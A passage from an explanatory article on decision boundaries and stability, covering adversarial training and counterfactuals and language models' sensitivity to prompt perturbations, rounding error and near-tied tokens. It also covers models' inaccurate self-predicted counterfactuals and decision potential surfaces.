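| MNIST, ε = 0.05 | 98.3% | 6.2% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.4% | 29.8% | 0.411 | 0.236 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 96.9% | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing, ordinary | 85.7% | 21.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
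| Housing, ε = 0.05 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 1.390 | 2.632 |
| Housing, ε = 0.1 | 81.0% | 57.2% | 1.224 | 2.884 |
| Housing, ε = 0.3 | 77.1% | 64.7% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

For digits, adversarial training lowered implausibility by about 6% just past the boundary and by up to 43% after the longer search. In Senthilkumar's example of a 3 changed into an 8, the robust network's result looks far more like an 8. For housing, adversarial training lowered implausibility just past the boundary but raised it after the longer search. Senthilkumar suggests that the training moved the inputs most typical according to the network away from the real data.

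The gain just past the boundary may come partly from distance, because a robust network's boundary is farther from the original digit. The search has to change the digit more before it can stop, and a larger change may bring it closer to the target class. This objection applies less to the longer search, which doesn't stop at the boundary. Augustin and colleagues reported in 2020 that counterfactuals from robust image models show more features of the target class, but they judged this by eye. The measurements here come from one simple network design per dataset, so they support the claim for digits more than for images in general.

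### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

A language model, which answers questions in ordinary text, can simply be asked what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the reply is true. They used three yes-or-no tasks:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education (1,920 possible inputs);
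- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 inputs);
- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 inputs).

The tasks are small enough that the researchers could run each model on every possible input. This gave them the model's entire decision boundary and, for each input, the exact smallest change that would change the model's output. The model's accuracy in predicting incomes or heart disease didn't matter, because the test only compared its explanations with its own outputs.

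After each answer, Mayne and colleagues asked the model to revise the input so that it would have given the other answer. A revision is valid if the model gives that other answer when shown the revised input in a new conversation. To measure distance, they divided the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaged the results over the features. In the income task, adding ten years of age and one of the 23 steps in education is a distance of (10/79 + 1/23)/2, or about 0.085. The excess distance is how much farther a valid revision is from the original input than the closest revision that would have worked.

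They tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. These are the averages over the seven models, first for a plain request and then for a request to make the smallest change that would work:

| Task | Valid, plain request | Excess distance | Valid, smallest change requested | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 0.127 | 36.3% | 0.019 |
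| House prices | 95.6% | 0.363 | 19.6% | 0.026 |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 0.357 | 27.1% | 0.021 |

With a plain request, the models nearly always changed the answer, but their edits were larger than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. This shows that o3 would call that house expensive, but almost nothing about where its decision boundary is.

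When asked for the smallest change, the models mostly made revisions too small to alter the answer. The revisions that did alter it were close to minimal, but this is partly because a tiny change works only if the input was already near the decision boundary. The models found an exact smallest change for 14.9% of inputs on average, compared with 2.9% when they weren't asked for the smallest one. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

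Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. An unstable decision boundary explains little, at least for Llama on the income task, where 91.4% of the failed revisions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Trouble with the distance measure isn't a sufficient explanation either, since o3 always picked the closest of four houses in a separate test. In 30 reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek model, the researchers found no case where the model explicitly tried to predict its own answer to the revised input. It often wrote about the decision boundary of some other model that it couldn't examine. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and its predictions were often wrong.

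All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and later ones may do better. Anyone who gets such an explanation can test it by giving the model the revised input in a new conversation. This shows whether the revision changes the prediction, but finding out whether a smaller revision would also have changed it requires a search.

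## Stability and boundaries in language models

A language model processes a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a vector called an embedding, passes these vectors through many layers, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the process. Under greedy decoding, the model adds the token with the highest logit, so each step is a classification with perhaps 150,000 classes.

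The ε-ball doesn't carry over to prompts because text is discrete. There is no word halfway between "cat" and "car", so a change to a prompt can't be arbitrarily small. The number of changed words is a distance, but a poor one, because adding "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning and rewording the whole prompt may preserve it.

A change in output is also harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier. A classifier's label either changes or stays the same, but two replies from a language model can differ in every sentence and agree in substance, or share their first fifty tokens and reach opposite conclusions.

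Researchers therefore use three substitutes for a small change:

- A rewording that keeps the meaning. If the answer stays the same, it depends on what the prompt asks and not on how someone typed it.
- A small shift in the vectors that represent the tokens. Norms apply again here, so stability means that the prompt is some distance from a boundary inside the model. But most shifted vectors correspond to no text, so a user may be unable to cause the nearest flip.
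- Rounding error in the arithmetic, with the prompt unchanged. Stability means that another computer would give the same reply. It doesn't show that a reworded prompt would.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways:

- word-level changes, such as typos, missing small words, extra spaces, and split or merged words;
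- padding, with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt;
- additions, such as a persona or an emotional appeal;
- paraphrases, which the language model GPT-4o wrote.

They tested two commercial models and six whose weights anyone can download. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original questions and how many percentage points it lost under the most harmful change of each kind.

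| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
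| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes hurt every model, and the largest models did only slightly better than the smallest. These changes are not small, since each word has a 50% chance of getting typos at the default setting. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, and both Llama 3.1 models scored about two to three points higher on them. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

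Some of the losses in accuracy may come from the format of the answer. Quotation marks around the prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B to 21.9%, which is no better than guessing among four options. The benchmark counts only answers inside a required tag, so a correct answer without the tag gets no credit. In a separate test on programming tasks, models copied split words from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run.

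A model's prediction should stay stable only if the right answer stays the same, so the researchers checked whether it did. They used a language model to review 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes, and it flagged only five as having lost information needed for the answer. One cause was splitting a phrase such as "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the model's judgements 94% of the time.

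A fall in accuracy can understate instability, because some wrong answers become right while right ones become wrong. Romanou and colleagues therefore also looked at each question separately. If $p_i$ is the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, the total variance in correctness is

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_i(p_i) + \text{average}_i\big[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

The first term is large if some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large if a model sometimes gets the same question right and sometimes wrong. If a model with 50% accuracy always gets the same half of the questions right, the second term is zero. If it instead gets each question right in half of that question's versions, the second term accounts for all the variance. The second term accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the downloadable models, and more than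 a quarter for the commercial ones. Each model answered each version only once, so these shares also include any variation between runs.

A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six downloadable models in 63% of cases. One swap between neighbours is enough to count, and it lowers the rank correlation only from 1 to 0.94. But padding with quotation marks or line breaks reshuffled the ranking considerably when the prompt contained no worked examples, lowering the average correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67.

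Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 get more questions right, but it reduced the loss under three word-level changes only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may explain why it scored lower than a much smaller Qwen model before the changes. Both commercial models date from 2025, and the results in the table may not apply to newer models or models that reason at length.

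### A bound on the change in probability

Why would two prompts with the same meaning get different answers? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the reason in the model's hidden vectors. Let h₀ be the vector at the last token of one prompt, in some chosen layer, and let h₁ be the corresponding vector for a reworded prompt. Write π(y | h) for the probability that the model gives to the next token y. If the two vectors are close, calculus gives the approximation

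$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \;\approx\; \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side can't exceed the product of two lengths, so

$$\big|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\big| \;\lesssim\; \big\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\big\|_2 \;\big\|h_1 - h_0\big\|_2$$

The left side is the change in the log probability of y. On the right, the gradient's length measures how steeply that log probability changes around h₀, and the other factor is how far the rewording moved the vector. For example, with a gradient of length 0.05 and a distance of 10, the log probability could change by up to 0.5, which would multiply or divide the probability by at most 1.65. If no token's log probability changes by more than 0.5, the predicted token stays the same as long as its original log probability was more than 1 above every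 other token's.

The formula uses the sign ≲ because it drops every term beyond the first, so the product is not a guaranteed limit. If the log probability is at a peak, its gradient is zero and the formula predicts no change, however far the vector moves. Liu and Chu justify the approximation on the grounds that the prompts are close in meaning, but their measurements show that the vectors need not be close. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones.

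They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image network that they trained on CIFAR-10 pulled images of the same class together. The comparison is uneven. They rescaled the image network's vectors to length 1, so the distance between two of them can't exceed 2. The language model's distances grew from 0 to 70, so they can't have rescaled its vectors in the same way. Part of that growth may reflect longer vectors in later layers.

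Liu and Chu got better evidence that these vectors matter by intervening on them. They ran one prompt, replaced its hidden vector at a chosen layer with the vector from a reworded prompt, and let the model continue. For Qwen 1.5 4B on school science questions, the average difference in log probability between the two prompts was 2.49, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the vector a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73, a factor of about 2. If this one vector determined the prediction, as the formula assumes, the difference would have fallen to zero. The remaining difference presumably comes from the vectors of earlier tokens, which later layers also use.

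Typos usually moved the hidden vectors farthest, then changes in spacing and punctuation, then synonyms. This agrees with the losses in *Brittlebench*. Liu and Chu's paper contradicts itself on whether rearranging a prompt template moves the vectors more than replacing a word in it. All 11 models in the study were small, with at most about four billion parameters.

### When rounding changes the reply

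Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. The popular 16-bit format BF16 has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, and then 1, gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why greedy decoding, which in theory involves no randomness, can produce different replies to the same prompt.

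The order of addition depends on things that users rarely see, such as how many requests a server processes together in a batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that this batch size can change how the software splits up its sums. The same prompt may therefore get a different reply when the server is busy. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) separates this effect from differences between processors by comparing repeated runs on one type of graphics processor, then runs on different types.

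Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations on AIME'24, a set of competition problems. The standard deviation was zero in the 32-bit format FP32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one counts for more than three points. On the larger MATH500 test, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

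Rounding changes a reply when two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in another. Once the model adds a different token, everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured the logit margin between the top two tokens when a change of number format alters a reply. They gave six small models the same mathematics and programming prompts on identical hardware in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Between 49% and 100% of the replies differed, depending on the model and benchmark. TinyLlama's replies differed for 59 of 100 mathematics prompts, with a median margin of about 0.00001 at the step they examined. In 30 of those 59 cases, BF16 gave the top two tokens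 exactly the same logit. For prompts whose replies agreed, the median margin at a matching step was 5.9.

A model can be stable at almost every token but unstable for most prompts, because a whole reply is likely to contain at least one near-tie. The margin was below 0.001 at only 0.7% to 1.4% of steps. If the rate is 1% and the steps are independent, a 200-token reply has an 87% chance of containing at least one such step.

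Du and colleagues tested this explanation by recomputing the final layer in FP32 only at the near-ties. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical replies by 22 to 36 percentage points for the models that benefited. The fix stopped working with batches of eight or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated.

Different text often leads to the same result. Only 26.2% of the programs that Qwen 2.5 3B wrote were identical in the two formats, yet 97.6% of the pairs either both passed or both failed the tests. But on school mathematics problems, changing the format altered whether the model's final answer was correct for 19% of prompts.

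### A boundary in fragments

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) shifted a prompt's embeddings by a set distance in a chosen direction and measured the change in the final hidden vector, from which the model computes its logits. They describe three ranges of shift size. The smallest shifts disappear in rounding and leave the vector unchanged. Slightly larger shifts survive, but rounding errors then grow from layer to layer until the direction of the shift hardly matters. With much larger shifts, such as 0.1, the effect depends on the direction again, as it would in exact arithmetic.

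For one prompt to Llama 3.1 8B in FP32, the largest shift that left the final vector unchanged averaged about 10⁻¹⁰ across 4,096 directions. A larger shift can change the last digits of that vector without changing the answer. On 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark, the model's logit margin averaged 0.535 during tiny shifts of this kind, with a reported minimum of 0.504, so the typical prediction was far from changing.

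Islam and colleagues had to construct a near-tie to see predictions change. They moved the embeddings of the prompt "The capital of France is" to a point where the top two tokens had almost equal logits. Around this point, they drew two-dimensional slices with sides of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and recorded which of the two tokens had the higher logit at each of about 40,000 grid points. The slices had between 779 and 866 separate regions, and about 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens. This would be 50% if the two tokens were equally common and randomly assigned to points, so the pattern was not pure noise.

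These maps describe the immediate surroundings of a tie, not typical prompts. Islam and colleagues' measurements show that rounding affects the final vector in every direction they tried, which is a weaker result than their claim that the fragmented geometry pervades the whole embedding space. Such small effects can change the top token only where the margin is nearly zero. On this evidence, the computed boundary is a very thin band in which rounding determines the token.

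Their averaging test suggests that the underlying function is smoother than rounding errors make it appear. A single measurement of the model's sensitivity in its steepest direction gave a value above 900. Averaging over 100 slightly different shifts brought it to about 600, close to the 615 obtained with calculus.

### The boundary between whole replies

A near-tie between tokens concerns one step, but users care about the complete reply. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, treat every possible reply as a class. The probability of a reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

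$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The decision boundary is then the set of prompts for which two different replies tie for the highest probability:

$$B = \{\, x : P(y_v \mid x) = P(y_w \mid x) \ge P(y_u \mid x) \text{ for every other reply } y_u \,\}$$

Defining a language model's decision boundary as the inputs where its two most probable replies tie copies the definition for image classifiers, but it doesn't always locate the point where the model's output changes. Suppose a reply starts with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and is otherwise just "No". After "Yes", the model continues with "it is" 60% of the time and "certainly" 40% of the time. Greedy decoding produces "Yes, it is", which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, although the most probable complete reply is "No", at 0.40. As the probability of "Yes" rises, greedy decoding switches from "No" to "Yes,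 it is" at 0.5, but the two replies don't tie until 0.625.

Because prompts are discrete, the most probable reply can change from one prompt to the next without any prompt producing an exact tie, so the boundary may also be empty. When a tie does occur, the two leading replies may have the same meaning and differ only in a comma.

Nobody can compute this boundary exactly for a model in ordinary use. Qwen 3 8B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and can handle sequences of 32,768 tokens, which allows about 10^169,790 replies by Liang and colleagues' count. Mayne and colleagues could map entire boundaries only because their tasks had two answers and few possible inputs.

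Liang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether a prompt is on the boundary with a number, the decision potential:

$$\Phi(x) = \big(\log P(y_{1*} \mid x) - \log P(y_{2*} \mid x)\big)^2$$

Here $y_{1*}$ and $y_{2*}$ are the most probable and second most probable replies. The potential is zero exactly when their probabilities are equal, and it grows as the first becomes more probable relative to the second. In the example, it is (log 0.40 − log 0.36)², or about 0.011. Plotting the potential over many prompts gives the decision potential surface, and the boundary is where the surface's height is zero.

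Finding the top two replies would still require a search through all of them, so the practical method samples K replies from the model and uses the two most probable ones in the sample. The estimate is exact if the sample contains the true top two. If these have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance of finding both is at least

$$1 - (1-p_1)^K - (1-p_2)^K$$

If two outputs have probabilities p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.001, 1,000 samples will include both about 63% of the time, and 10,000 samples almost always will. Even the most probable wording of a long reply may have a probability far below one in a billion, so any practical number of samples would be unlikely to include it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest analysing such replies one token at a time.

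They also give an error bound proportional to 1/√K, but it accounts only for the chance of missing the best reply, not the second-best. Suppose the best reply has a probability of 0.5, the second-best one in a million, and all the others one in a billion each. A sample of 10,000 replies misses the second-best 99% of the time, and the estimated potential is then 401 instead of 172. Yet the bound would put the error below about 11 with at least 90% probability.

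In their experiments, the estimates settled as K grew. With 10,000 samples, the error was below 64 in 90% of cases, measured against an estimate from 20,000 samples because the true value was unavailable. An error of 64 is large near the boundary, where a prompt with a true potential of 0 could appear to have a potential of 64, as if its most probable reply were about 3,000 times as probable as the next.

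For a single token, the method needs no sampling. The difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so the potential is the square of the logit margin, which can be computed from one pass through the model. As with image classifiers, this margin is not a distance to the boundary, so a high potential doesn't show how many words would have to change to alter the model's answer.
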